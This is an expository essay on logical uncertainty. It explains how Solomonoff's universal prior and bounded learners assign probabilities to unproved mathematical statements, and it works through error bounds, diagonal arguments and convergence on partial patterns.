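# Universal priors and bounded programs as learners of unproved mathematical statements

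## Uncertainty about statements that logic already settles

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from axioms one already accepts. The usual example is a digit of π too far out for anyone to compute, such as digit number 10^100. The definition of π fixes that digit, so nothing about it is random. Yet a person who had to bet that it is a 7 would want odds of nine to one, which corresponds to a probability of 1/10. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that people settle on this probability even though nobody has proved that the ten digits appear equally often in π.

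Partial knowledge changes the probability in the ordinary way. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, observes that a bettor who learns only that the digit is odd should assign a probability of 1/5 to a 7. By the prime number theorem, a large number N that nobody has tried to divide is prime with probability about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 2,300 for a thousand-digit number. For MacFie, a person's probability for a statement encodes the payoffs they would accept if they had to bet on it.

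Kurt Gödel thought that general laws about numbers could have probabilities too. His example was the claim that, for every n, at least one digit between the n-th and the n²-th digit of π differs from zero. Its probability, he wrote, converges toward 1 as one checks more and more cases. The logician George Boolos asked in reply for which n the probability would exceed .999. MacFie quotes both. Boolos's question is hard to dismiss because Gödel gave no rule for computing the probability.

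### Logical omniscience

Ordinary probability theory allows only two probabilities, 0 and 1, for the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, so it rules out an intermediate value such as 1/10. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows this with the law that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies the claim, since a provable statement follows from anything, and a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the negation makes the claim's probability 0.

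The difficulty arises for every coherent assignment of probabilities that is certain of the axioms. Yuan calls an assignment coherent if it meets three conditions: a trivially true sentence gets probability one, equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, and the probability of A equals that of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". By a theorem that Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman, every coherent assignment that is certain of the axioms amounts to drawing at random from their models, which are the mathematical structures in which all the axioms hold. The probability of a sentence is its chance of being true in the model drawn. A theorem is true in every model, so it gets probability one, however long its shortest proof.

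Philosophers and logicians use the term logical omniscience for the assumption that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows. Rohit Parikh gave an early statement of the problem in 1987. His *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (2007) points out the absurd result that anyone who knew the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, would know all its theorems. I. J. Good had recognised the same problem in probability in 1950, and Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) quotes Savage's complaint and tries to weaken the theory of personal probability so that it fits people who have not yet done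 the computation. Gaifman took up the problem again in a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources.

The standard defence of the probability axioms is that an opponent can take money from anyone who breaks them. In Parikh's example, Carol gives 0.3 to X, 0.3 to Y and 0.8 to "X or Y". An opponent who stakes $3 on X, $3 on Y and $2 against "X or Y", all at her odds, gains at least $2 whatever happens. Parikh concludes that Carol's beliefs are unwise but possible to hold. The defence is also weaker for digit number 10^100 of π than for Carol's beliefs, because an opponent must compute the digit to be sure of a profit, whereas simple arithmetic on three numbers exposes Carol's mistake.

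Logicians have proposed several models of reasoners who are not logically omniscient. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella (2007) compare four, including models in which the agent is unaware of some sentences and models that allow impossible worlds, and find that the four differ in what they can express once probabilities are added. These models describe a limited reasoner, but they do not by themselves determine what probability it should assign to an unproved sentence.

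Mathematicians use informal rules to judge how plausible an unproved statement is. George Pólya collected many of them in his work on plausible reasoning, such as the rule that if A is analogous to B and A turns out to be true, B becomes more credible. In the discussion below Yuan's essay, the philosopher David Corfield works through an example in Pólya's spirit. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. Suppose the probability that the formula is wrong and still passes this test is 0.1. By Bayes's rule, confidence rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. The calculation seems sensible, but it starts from two numbers that a logically omniscient reasoner could not have, and Corfield offers no way to choose them other than the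 judgement of the person doing the calculation.

### Undecided sentences and independent ones

A sentence is undecided for a reasoner who has neither proved nor disproved it. A sentence is independent of a set of axioms if no proof or disproof from those axioms exists. A claim about the distant digit of π is undecided but not independent, because the full calculation would prove or disprove it. The classic example of a sentence independent of Peano arithmetic is "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which means that its axioms never lead to a contradiction. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this sentence if it is consistent, and cannot disprove it if it proves only true statements.

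Coherent probabilities work well for independent sentences. Some models of Peano arithmetic contain extra "numbers" that make the sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" true, so a random draw from the models can give consistency a probability strictly between zero and one. Yuan explains that a reasoner who comes to accept consistency then discards those models. This approach doesn't help with the digits of π, which are the same in every model. Scott Garrabrant, in a note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, republished with one of his papers, describes work on independent sentences as a way to "change the question" in the hope of learning something about the original one.

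Independence also means that a statement can be true without being provable. Nearly all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and if they are right, its consistency is a truth about numbers that its own axioms cannot prove. A learner that is corrected by proofs will never receive a correction on such a statement. MacFie leaves out independent statements because a bet on one would never pay out. Some statements can be independent only if they are true. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. If it is false, then, as Parikh notes, arithmetic can prove it false by exhibiting one even number that is not such a sum.

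### From proofs to a sequence of bits

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It follows a finite table of instructions for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time. A machine with a very small table can test whether a binary number is even by going to the last digit and accepting if it is 0 or rejecting if it is 1. Other machines may never stop. For example, a machine that searches the odd numbers for one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors will halt only if such a number exists, and nobody knows whether it does. A universal Turing machine takes the description of any other machine as input and imitates it, so this one machine can run every program.

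Checking a formal proof is mechanical, so a program can eventually find every theorem. It generates every finite string of symbols, shorter ones first and in alphabetical order within each length, tests whether each is a valid proof from the axioms, and records what the valid ones prove. The sentences of the formal language can be listed in the same order, with φ_N as the Nth sentence. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the axioms of ZFC, the set theory that serves as a foundation for most of mathematics. Its machine L accepts N if ZFC proves φ_N, rejects N if ZFC disproves it, and otherwise runs forever.

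The search turns mathematics into a sequence of bits with gaps in it. Bit N becomes 1 when the search finds a proof of sentence N and 0 when it finds a disproof; until then it is blank. With Peano arithmetic as the axioms and four sentences in place of the infinite list, the record looks like this:

| Sentence | Early in the search | After unlimited search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
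| Digit number 10^100 of π is a 7 | blank | 1 or 0 |
| Peano arithmetic is consistent | blank | blank |

Stronger axioms fill some of the gaps. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, though it leaves a new gap at its own consistency.

The learner must assign a probability to bit N before the search fills it in. The environment is whatever supplies the correct bit for each sentence. *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes one standard from the existing theory of binary sequence prediction, under which a predictor is universally reliable if it converges on every sequence that a Turing machine can compute. The sequence of mathematical truths is not computable, because no program can output all the proved and disproved bits correctly, even if it can set the independent bits to any value.

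### Short programs and wrong guesses

Most learners for this task favour simple explanations and measure simplicity by program length. The programs should be self-delimiting, which means that a program's own bits mark where it ends. The codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 have this property because none is the beginning of another, so the string 110010 can only split into 110, 0 and 10. The codes 0 and 01 lack it, because a 0 could be a whole program or the start of 01. If every program of length ℓ in a self-delimiting set gets the weight 2^−ℓ, the weights never add up to more than one (for the four codes above, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1), so they can serve as probabilities. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior uses weights of this kind.

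The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short program prints it. The first million binary digits of π also have low complexity, although they look like coin flips. A million actual coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, since no program does much better than listing them. Changing the universal machine changes every complexity by at most a constant, but the constant matters because, as MacFie notes, the choice of machine can give any single string almost any probability. K is also uncomputable, because a shorter program may still be running and there is in general no way to find out whether it will halt with the right output.

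Log loss measures how wrong a guess was by taking minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the correct answer. In base 2, a guess of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit either way, a probability of 0.9 for the truth has a loss of 0.15 bits, and a probability of zero for the truth has an infinite loss. Suppose a learner must judge "this digit is a 7" for many distant digits of π, and one in ten of these claims is true. Its average loss per claim is 0.47 bits if it always answers 0.1, 0.68 bits if it always answers 0.01, and 0.64 bits if it always answers 0.3. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that the true frequency is the uniquely best constant answer.

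### Two kinds of convergence

One test of a learner is whether P_n(φ), its probability for a sentence φ after n rounds of thinking, converges as n grows, and whether the limits for different sentences form a coherent assignment. Convergence is easy to arrange for a provable sentence, since the learner can also run a proof search and set the probability to 1 when it finds a proof. But the test is weak, because it doesn't constrain the probabilities at any finite n. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner considering two incompatible claims, that a program outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1. The reasoner could be certain of both until it ran the program, then correct itself, and still pass the test.

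Another test is whether quick guesses have the right frequencies over a class of similar sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues argue in their paper on the Benford test that if a question belongs to a class whose members have been true 25% of the time, a hurried answer should be close to 0.25, even though each member's own probability will end at zero or one. In the MIRI note, Garrabrant proposes stating this as a limit by making the questions harder as the machine gets more time. The n-th question is about a digit of π whose position grows too fast for the machine ever to compute the digit in the time allowed, and the machine passes if its answers converge to 1/10. The limit here is taken along the list of sentences, and sentence number N has a time bound of T(N) steps. Other classes have other frequencies. For example, the leading digits of huge powers of 3 should be 1 about 30% of the time.

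The test needs a class of sentences because the best probability for a single sentence is its truth value, and some program has that value built in. Parikh makes a similar point about Goldbach's conjecture, that computational difficulty makes sense only for an infinite family of questions. Using one known class is not much better, since a programmer can build in the frequency of true sentences in it. The learner therefore has to find the right frequency for every class of some broad kind, without being told which class a sentence belongs to.

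To a reasoner limited to T(N) steps, the distant digits of π may be as alike as coin tosses, and it can then do no better than rely on their frequency. Gottlob Frege thought mathematics was poor ground for induction because it lacks the uniformity of other fields, and MacFie grants that mathematical propositions, unlike repeated draws from an urn, are distinct and distinguishable. But telling them apart can take more time than a bounded reasoner has.

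A learner can meet one of these demands without meeting the other. The algorithm in the Benford paper learns frequencies but is not designed to satisfy the probability axioms in the limit, while several earlier proposals converge to coherent probabilities but guarantee nothing about guesses made in limited time. Neither demand specifies how much computation a learner may use. MacFie warns against Solomonoff's prior because an uncomputable prior cannot be the right tradeoff between accuracy and computation. Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Logical Induction*, accept that the prior is uncomputable but still use it as a benchmark that a good reasoner, given enough time, should at least match.

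## Solomonoff's universal prior and its error bound on theorems

Solomonoff's universal prior, written M, is a rule for predicting the next bit of a sequence from the bits seen so far. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form around 1970. M gives weight to every program that could have produced the data, with more weight for shorter programs. If some program computes the sequence, M's total error on it is finite, with a limit set by the program's length. No program computes the sequence of theorems, but a similar and surprisingly small limit applies to M's total error on its first million bits.

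### Building M from programs

The definition of M uses a monotone machine, which is a Turing machine that reads its program one bit at a time, prints its output one bit at a time, and can never erase a printed bit. A program may print forever, or it may print a few bits and then keep running without printing any more.

To find M(x) for a string x, list every program that makes the machine print x, possibly with more bits after it. Strike out any program that merely extends a shorter one on the list. Then give each remaining program p of length ℓ(p) the weight 2^−ℓ(p) and add up the weights:

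M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), over the remaining programs p.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) use this definition in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. M(x) is also the probability that a program's output begins with x when fair coin tosses determine the program's bits.

A toy machine with only four programs, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, makes the arithmetic visible:

| Program | Weight | Output |
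| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1111… |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1010… |
| 110 | 1/8 | 110110… |
| 111 | 1/8 | 11, then nothing |

All four outputs begin with 1, so M(1) = 1. Three of them begin with 11, so M(11) = 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/4. Only the output of program 0 begins with 111, so M(111) = 1/2, and only the output of program 110 begins with 110, so M(110) = 1/8.

M predicts the next bit by conditioning. It divides the weight of the programs that fit both the old data and the new bit by the weight of those that fit the old data. After 11, the probability of another 1 is M(111)/M(11) = 2/3, and the probability of a 0 is M(110)/M(11) = 1/6. These add up to only 5/6, because the remaining 1/6 is the share of the program that prints nothing after 11. Mathematicians call a function that can lose probability in this way a semimeasure. Solomonoff also defined a normalised M, which rescales the two probabilities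 to 4/5 and 1/5.

The real M uses a universal monotone machine, which can imitate every other monotone machine. It first reads a self-delimiting code that names the machine to imitate, and then it reads that machine's program. If the code for machine L has length a, every program for L also works on the universal machine at a cost of a extra bits. The weight that L gives to any string x therefore reappears in M(x), multiplied by 2^−a:

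M(x) ≥ 2^−a · M_L(x) for every string x.

This property is called dominance. The factor 2^−a depends on L but not on x, so it stays the same however long the data become. Levin's version of the theory obtains the same functions as weighted averages of all the semimeasures that a computation can approximate from below.

### The bound on a computable sequence

Suppose a program of length K prints the infinite sequence x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on. This program alone contributes 2^−K to M(x_1…x_n) for every n. Let p_t be the probability that M gives to the true bit x_t after seeing the bits before it. Multiplying these conditional probabilities together gives back the probability of the whole string, so

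p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n ≥ M(x_1…x_n) ≥ 2^−K.

Taking minus the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−ln p_1 − ln p_2 − … − ln p_n ≤ K ln 2.

The left side is the total log loss, measured in natural units. In base 2 the same inequality limits the total loss to K bits. Since 1 − p is never larger than −ln p, the ordinary errors obey the same limit:

(1 − p_1) + (1 − p_2) + … + (1 − p_n) ≤ K ln 2 ≈ 0.69 K.

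The bound does not depend on n, so it holds for the whole infinite sequence. If K is the Kolmogorov complexity defined by a separate machine for self-delimiting programs, the right side needs an additive constant, because the monotone machine must first read instructions for simulating that machine.

On the sequence 1111…, the toy machine gives the true bit probabilities of 1, 3/4, 2/3 and then 1 forever. The losses are 0, 0.415 and 0.585 bits, which add up to exactly 1 bit, the length of the program 0. The errors are 0, 1/4 and 1/3, which add up to 0.58, below the bound of 0.69.

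For a sequence with a program of 1,000 bits, M's errors add up to at most 693. M also gives the true bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 1,000 times, since each such prediction adds at least one bit of log loss. The bound doesn't determine when the errors occur. For example, a sequence can be all zeros except for a single 1 at an enormous position with a short description, such as 10^(10^100). Its program is short, but M will almost certainly predict the 1 wrongly after a very long run of good predictions.

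Dominance also implies that M's total loss exceeds that of any other predictor in its mixture by at most log2(1/w) bits, where w is that predictor's weight. This holds on every sequence, computable or not. *Solomonoff Induction* uses the inequality to define a kind of optimality. For example, a predictor with weight 2^−20 can never beat M by more than 20 bits, though both may predict badly.

### Data that come from a random source

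Many sequences have a random element, and for those the right target is a probability rather than the next bit itself. Let μ be a computable probability distribution over infinite sequences, for example a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. Hutter (2002), in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, analyses a mixture that gives μ the weight w. The expected extra log loss from predicting with the mixture instead of μ is at most ln(1/w). At each step, the squared difference between the two sets of probabilities is no larger than that step's expected extra loss. With the weight w = 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, the result is

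expected sum of squared errors ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

If K(μ) is 20 bits, the limit is about 13.9. The expected number of predictions that miss the correct probability by more than 0.1 is then at most 13.9/0.01, or about 1,390, in an infinite sequence.

It follows that M's probabilities converge to those of μ with probability one, which still allows exceptional sequences. Marcus Hutter and Andrei Muchnik proved in 2007 that, for some versions of M, the exceptions include a sequence that is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin. Per Martin-Löf made the idea of a typical sequence precise in 1966 by defining a sequence as random for μ if it passes every effective statistical test for having come from μ. Levin found an equivalent condition, that M(x_1…x_n) never exceeds a fixed multiple of μ(x_1…x_n).

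Saarinen's master's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), extends their construction from the fair coin to other computable distributions μ that keep the probability of each next bit between ε and 1 − ε for some fixed ε > 0. For each such μ, some version of M fails on some sequence that is random for μ.

The construction builds a sequence α one bit at a time. It appends a 0 if M gives the resulting string no more probability than μ does, and otherwise it appends a 1. This keeps M's probability at or below μ's on every prefix of α, so α is Martin-Löf random. As better approximations to M arrive from below, the estimate of α can only move later in dictionary order. A computation can therefore approximate a semimeasure ν that puts μ's weight on everything before α in that order. Wherever α continues with 0 and then 1, ν gives the 0 probability one, because every string with a 1 in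 its place comes after α.

Mixing nine parts of ν with one part of M produces another universal prior. For a fair coin, this new prior gives the 0 at each of those places a probability of at least 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.69, although the correct value is 1/2. The pattern 01 occurs infinitely often in α, so the error never dies out. (For other distributions, Saarinen estimates one ratio by its lower limit, 1/(1 − ε)², where the proof needs the upper limit, 1/ε². Giving M a smaller share of the mixture repairs the step.)

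Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2015 that every universal mixture, not just specially built ones, has some random sequence on which its probabilities for the two possible bits do not both converge to 1/2. Saarinen extends this result to the same wider family of distributions. M therefore fails to converge on some sequences that look typical, but these sequences have probability zero under μ and none of them is computable, so the K ln 2 bound still holds.

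### Counting theorems

The bound applies to mathematics once the theorems are encoded as a sequence of bits. Given a consistent set of axioms, such as ZFC, and a list of all sentences, bit N is 1 if the axioms prove φ_N, the Nth sentence, and 0 otherwise. Disproved and independent sentences both get a 0, so every bit is defined.

No program computes all of these bits, so the infinite sequence has no finite K, although every finite prefix does. The universal monotone machine can simulate any self-delimiting program that prints a string x and halts, so M(x) is at least a constant times 2^−K(x). The dominance argument then bounds the summed error on the first n sentences by K(x_1…x_n) ln 2 plus a constant.

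Specifying which of the first n sentences are theorems takes about log n bits, rather than one bit for each sentence. This follows from Barzdin's lemma, which Barzdiņš (1968) proved for recursively enumerable sets in *Complexity of programs which recognize whether natural numbers not exceeding n belong*. A set of numbers is recursively enumerable if a program can list its members in some order, even if no program can recognise the non-members. The theorems form such a set, because a search through all proofs lists them. According to the lemma as stated in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008), a program given n needs at most log n + c further bits to print the first n membership bits of such a set, for some constant c.

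The proof relies on counting theorems. Suppose a program is given the fact that exactly three of the first eight sentences are theorems. It searches until it has found proofs of three of them, then marks the other five as non-theorems. In general, the program needs n and the number m of theorems among the first n sentences. It searches until it has proved m of them, prints a 1 for each theorem and a 0 for each of the other sentences, and stops. It always stops because each of the m theorems has a proof.

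Let n = 2^k. At least one sentence on the list, such as 0 = 1, is not a theorem, so m is less than 2^k and fits into k bits. The program must also include k, which takes about 2 log k bits in a simple self-delimiting code. A program that outputs all the provability bits therefore needs about k + 2 log k bits, plus the fixed length of the proof search.

For k = 20, the list has 1,048,576 sentences. The count m takes 20 bits. The number k takes 9 bits, five for its binary form, 10100, and four for the zeros in front that mark its length. The total is 29 bits, or about 30, and 30 × ln 2 is about 21. M's errors on these sentences therefore add up to about 21 plus a constant that depends on the machine. A learner that always answered 1/2 would have a summed error of 524,288.

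The constant includes the axioms, the rules of proof and the instructions for searching. If these took 1,000 bits, they would add 693 to the sum, far more than the 21. But they are counted only once, however long the list is. Doubling the length of the list adds only a little over one bit, which raises the permitted error by about 0.7.

Kummer (1994), in *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets*, shows that when a program does not receive n, the best general upper bound on complexity is 2 log n. The program then has to contain both n and m, and each can take log n bits. The error bound for a sequential learner avoids most of the bits for n. The learner's loss on the first n sentences cannot exceed its loss on a longer stretch, so one can round n up to the next power of two, which has a much shorter description. The remaining growth is not just a weakness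 of the proof, since *Kolmogorov complexity and computably enumerable sets* (2011) describes recursively enumerable sets whose first n bits have a complexity of at least log n for every n.

### Why this does not solve the problem

M is not computable, so its summed error of 21 over a million sentences does not solve the problem of logical uncertainty. As with K, the obstacle is that a program that is still running may yet print x. A computation can raise its estimate of M(x) step by step, but it cannot determine how far the estimate remains below the true value.

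An oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given program will ever stop, would let us calculate M to any accuracy. But we would then not need M to predict theorems, because we could learn bit N directly by using the oracle to check whether a search for a proof of φ_N ever stops.

The counting program in Barzdin's lemma also needs an enormous amount of computation. It stops only when it has found the last of its m theorems, and for a long list the length of that theorem's shortest proof may exceed any computable function of n. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* gives a second part of the lemma, which says that if programs must run within a computable time bound, some recursively enumerable set requires a constant fraction of n bits instead of about log n.

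The bound also assumes that the learner receives the correct bit after each prediction, before it predicts the next one. A proof search can supply this bit for theorems and for sentences that the axioms disprove, since consistent axioms cannot also prove the disproved sentences. For an independent sentence, the search runs forever and never returns the 0. The bound also assumes that the bits arrive in list order, whereas a real search finds an easy proof of sentence 900 long before a hard proof of sentence 12.

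Even with perfect feedback, M does not give the probabilities that a person with limited time would want. Suppose the sequence consists of the claims "digit n of π is a 7" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A short program calculates all of the answers, so M's errors have a finite sum and its probabilities for the true answers approach one. Its probability of a 7 therefore never settles on 1/10. This is the right behaviour given unlimited computing power, but it makes M nearly certain of distant digits of π. M's probabilities express uncertainty about which program is running but assume that each program's output is known, so they cannot represent most logical uncertainty.

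### True sentences are harder than provable ones

The small bound depends on provability. Suppose bit N instead records whether φ_N is true of the whole numbers, whether or not any axioms prove it. No program can list all the true sentences of arithmetic, so even if a program is given the number of truths in the first million sentences, say 600,000, it has no search that will find them all.

Gregory Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a universal machine for self-delimiting programs halts when coin flips choose its program. Equivalently, it is the sum of the weights 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p that halt, where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The first i binary digits of Ω determine which programs of up to i bits halt. One can identify them by running all programs in parallel and adding up the weights of those that halt, until the sum reaches the number formed by those i digits. Any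 program of at most i bits that is still running then will never halt, because its weight would push the total above Ω.

Given the first i digits of Ω, one can compute every string that a program of up to i bits prints, and then pick a string that is not among them. That string has a complexity above i, so the first i digits of Ω have a complexity of at least i minus a constant. Unlike the digits of π, they cannot be printed by a program much shorter than i bits.

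The claim "digit i of Ω is 1" is a sentence of arithmetic. It consists of a fixed text and a numeral for i, whose length is proportional to log i. The number of sentences grows exponentially with their length, so in a list that puts shorter sentences first, this one appears no later than about position C · i^d, where C and d are constants that depend on the notation. The first n sentences therefore include the claims for about (n/C)^(1/d) digits of Ω. M's total loss on the truths of arithmetic must grow at least as fast as this power of n, apart from a logarithmic correction.

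If C = 1 and d = 3, and we ignore the other constants, the provability bits for the first 2^60 sentences take about 60 + 2 log2(60), or 72, bits to describe. The truth values take at least about 2^20 bits, more than a million. Chaitin also proved that a set of axioms that proves only truths can settle only finitely many digits of Ω. Nearly all of the sentences about these digits, whose truth values require so many bits, are therefore independent, and stronger axioms would settle only finitely many more.

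### No computable predictor can take M's place

M's uncomputability matters more because no computable predictor converges on every computable sequence, as M does. The proof is a diagonal argument. Suppose that P is a computable predictor that does converge on all of them. We can build a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing as the next bit one to which P gives a probability of 1/2 or less. Since P is computable, so is the sequence. But P gives the true bit a probability of at most 1/2 at every step, so its log loss is at least one bit each time and it never converges, which contradicts the assumption.

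In *Solomonoff Induction*, Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher at LMU Munich, traces this argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Putnam wanted a universal method to detect every computable pattern and to be something a person could carry out. The argument shows that no method can meet both demands.

Levin's framework seems to avoid the conflict by allowing programs that may stop producing output. The resulting class of semimeasures includes the various versions of M, each of which dominates the whole class and can be approximated from below by a computation. But the predictions are ratios of two such quantities, and an estimated ratio can rise or fall as the estimates of its numerator and denominator improve.

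A second diagonal argument proves that M's predictions have no computable approximation from below. If they did, one could write 1s until the approximate probability of another 1 exceeded 1/2, then write a 0, and repeat this forever. Each run of 1s would end, because M's probability for another 1 converges to 1 if the 1s continue. The result would be a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s to which M gave a probability below 1/2, contradicting the K ln 2 bound. M's predictions are therefore only limit-computable. A program can produce estimates that eventually settle, but its output never shows when they have.

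In the same March 2026 preprint, Sterkenburg concludes that M is not a universal prediction method. Anyone who uses M must eventually stop refining their estimate of it and act. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and the diagonal argument applies to it. If no computable rule decides, M was never attainable. Widening the class to all limit-computable predictors doesn't help, because the diagonal argument applies to that class too. If one gives up on computability, a plain average over all computable probability distributions would serve the same purpose more simply, with no missing probability to explain.

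Defenders of M can answer that it is the best available compromise between Putnam's demands. Sterkenburg replies that one could just as well say it fails both. Solomonoff gave a more ambitious answer in 1997, when he called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for induction systems. On this view, M is an ideal that nobody needs to run, and practical methods come closer to it as they allow more programs and computing steps.

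Sterkenburg objects that the gold standard gives almost no guidance. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine and a time limit that make this predictor count as an approximation to M. Every computable approximation also loses the property that made M attractive, its convergence on all computable sequences. He also doubts that simplicity explains M's success, because the proofs use only dominance and the same family of priors arises from constructions in which program length plays no special role. Defenders could argue for one natural universal machine, but he regards that as an argument for a particular bias, of the kind every learner needs anyway.

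The objection to M as a method seems correct, and it applies fully to theorems, because the learner is uncertain about exactly what the missing computation would settle. The case against M as a standard of comparison is weaker. Once someone fixes a machine, the bound limits M's errors, and Sterkenburg does not dispute the inequality. For the first million sentences, the choice of machine matters only through the constant. No learner can have a summed error above 1,048,576 on them, so the bound is uninformative if the constant exceeds about 1.5 million bits. Someone could design a universal machine with a constant that large, but a proof search written in an ordinary programming language is far shorter. For theorems, then, a defender of M has to admit only a mild bias towards machines on which a proof checker is a short program.

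## Convergence on the predictable part of an unpredictable sequence

In the sequence 00 11 00 00 11 00…, every even bit repeats the odd bit before it. If the odd bits follow no computable rule, no program prints the whole sequence, but anyone can predict each even bit perfectly by copying the bit before it. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) wrote that whether M can do the same was unknown, though he expected that any child could.

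The copying rule is an example of a sub-pattern, a computable rule that fixes some bits of a sequence and leaves the rest free. Mathematical data can have the same form. If someone reads out sentences one at a time and gives the truth value of each, the next sentence may be unpredictable even when a rule determines its truth value.

### Why the earlier bounds are not enough

The K ln 2 bound on M's summed error covers the whole sequence only if some program prints it. Otherwise, the bound applies only to prefixes, whose complexity can grow without limit. If the odd bits are incompressible, the first million bits have a complexity of about 500,000, and the bound allows a summed error of about 347,000. This is enough for an error of 0.69 on every even bit, which is worse than guessing.

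If a fair coin produced the odd bits, the whole sequence would come from a computable distribution, and M's probabilities would converge to the right ones with probability one. But the odd bits may be neither computable nor typical of any computable distribution, in which case this result doesn't apply. M still dominates the predictor that gives each odd bit a probability of 1/2 and then copies it, so M's log loss on a million bits is at most 500,000 bits plus a constant. This bound limits only the total loss, so if M lost 400,000 bits on the odd positions, the bound would allow it to lose another 100,000 on the even ones.

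### Normalised M converges on total rules

The answer turns out to depend on the probability that M loses when programs stop printing. Normalised M removes this loss by rescaling the probabilities of 0 and 1 after every string x:

M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where b is the next bit.

Lattimore and colleagues represent a sub-pattern by a function f that takes the bits so far and returns 0, 1 or a blank. A blank means f makes no prediction, so f is an abstaining predictor. They require f to be total, meaning its program halts on every string. For the copying rule, f returns the last bit when the number of bits so far is odd, and a blank when it is even.

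Suppose f makes infinitely many predictions about a sequence, and all of them are correct. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the probability normalised M assigns to the correct bit converges to 1 along the positions where f makes a prediction. The other bits can be anything, and the theorem gives no guarantee about M's predictions of them.

The main application is classification. For example, a program that reads handwriting receives an image, guesses the character and then learns the correct label. A simple rule may connect the images with the labels even if no computable distribution describes which images arrive.

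The proof compares the programs that print a wrong bit with self-delimiting programs. Let y be the true string up to and including a bit that f predicts, and let y′ be the same string with its last bit flipped. The proof runs every program of the universal monotone machine and cuts off its output at the first bit that contradicts f. Because f is total, this check always finishes. A program that has printed y′ cannot erase the wrong bit, so every longer program that begins with it produces the same cut string. Dropping those longer programs leaves a self-delimiting set in which each program prints one finite string and stops.

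It follows that M(y′) is at most a constant times 2^−K(y′). Flipping the last bit of a string changes its complexity by at most a constant, so we can replace K(y′) with K(y). The denominator in the definition of normalised M is at least M(y), and so

M_norm(wrong bit) ≤ c · 2^−K(y) / M(y), for some constant c.

The ratio 2^−K(y)/M(y) is, up to a constant factor, the share of y's weight that comes from programs that print exactly y and then halt, which we call the halting share of y. Andreev and Kumok (2014) point out in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence* that this share does not shrink for the strings 01, 001, 0001 and so on. But these strings are not prefixes of one another, and along the prefixes of any single infinite sequence the halting share tends to zero, which completes the proof.

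Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved this last fact in 2010 in an unpublished note. Miller gave Andreev and Kumok a copy, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version. The error bounds in their paper imply convergence for every total rule, which gives the theorem a different, public proof.

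### Why normalisation matters

Without normalisation, convergence can fail even for the copying rule. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of repeated bits on which the probability M assigns to the correct even bit is infinitely often at least a fixed amount below 1.

The construction starts from a string z that M gives very little chance of continuing. For a chosen number n, a procedure builds z by computing increasing estimates of M. Whenever the estimate for one continuation of the current string exceeds 2^−n, the procedure appends the other bit. Each step abandons a continuation with weight greater than 2^−n, and the total weight is at most 1, so the string stops growing after fewer than 2^n steps. Both continuations of the final string z then have weight at most 2^−n. But z itself has weight at least a constant times 2^−K(n), because a program can encode n in about K(n) bits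 and carry out the procedure. For n = 20, the two continuations together weigh at most 2^−19, or about 0.000002. Since a simple code for n takes about 2 log n bits, z weighs at least about 1/400, up to a constant factor. M therefore gives the sequence a probability of less than 0.001 of continuing after z, again up to a constant factor.

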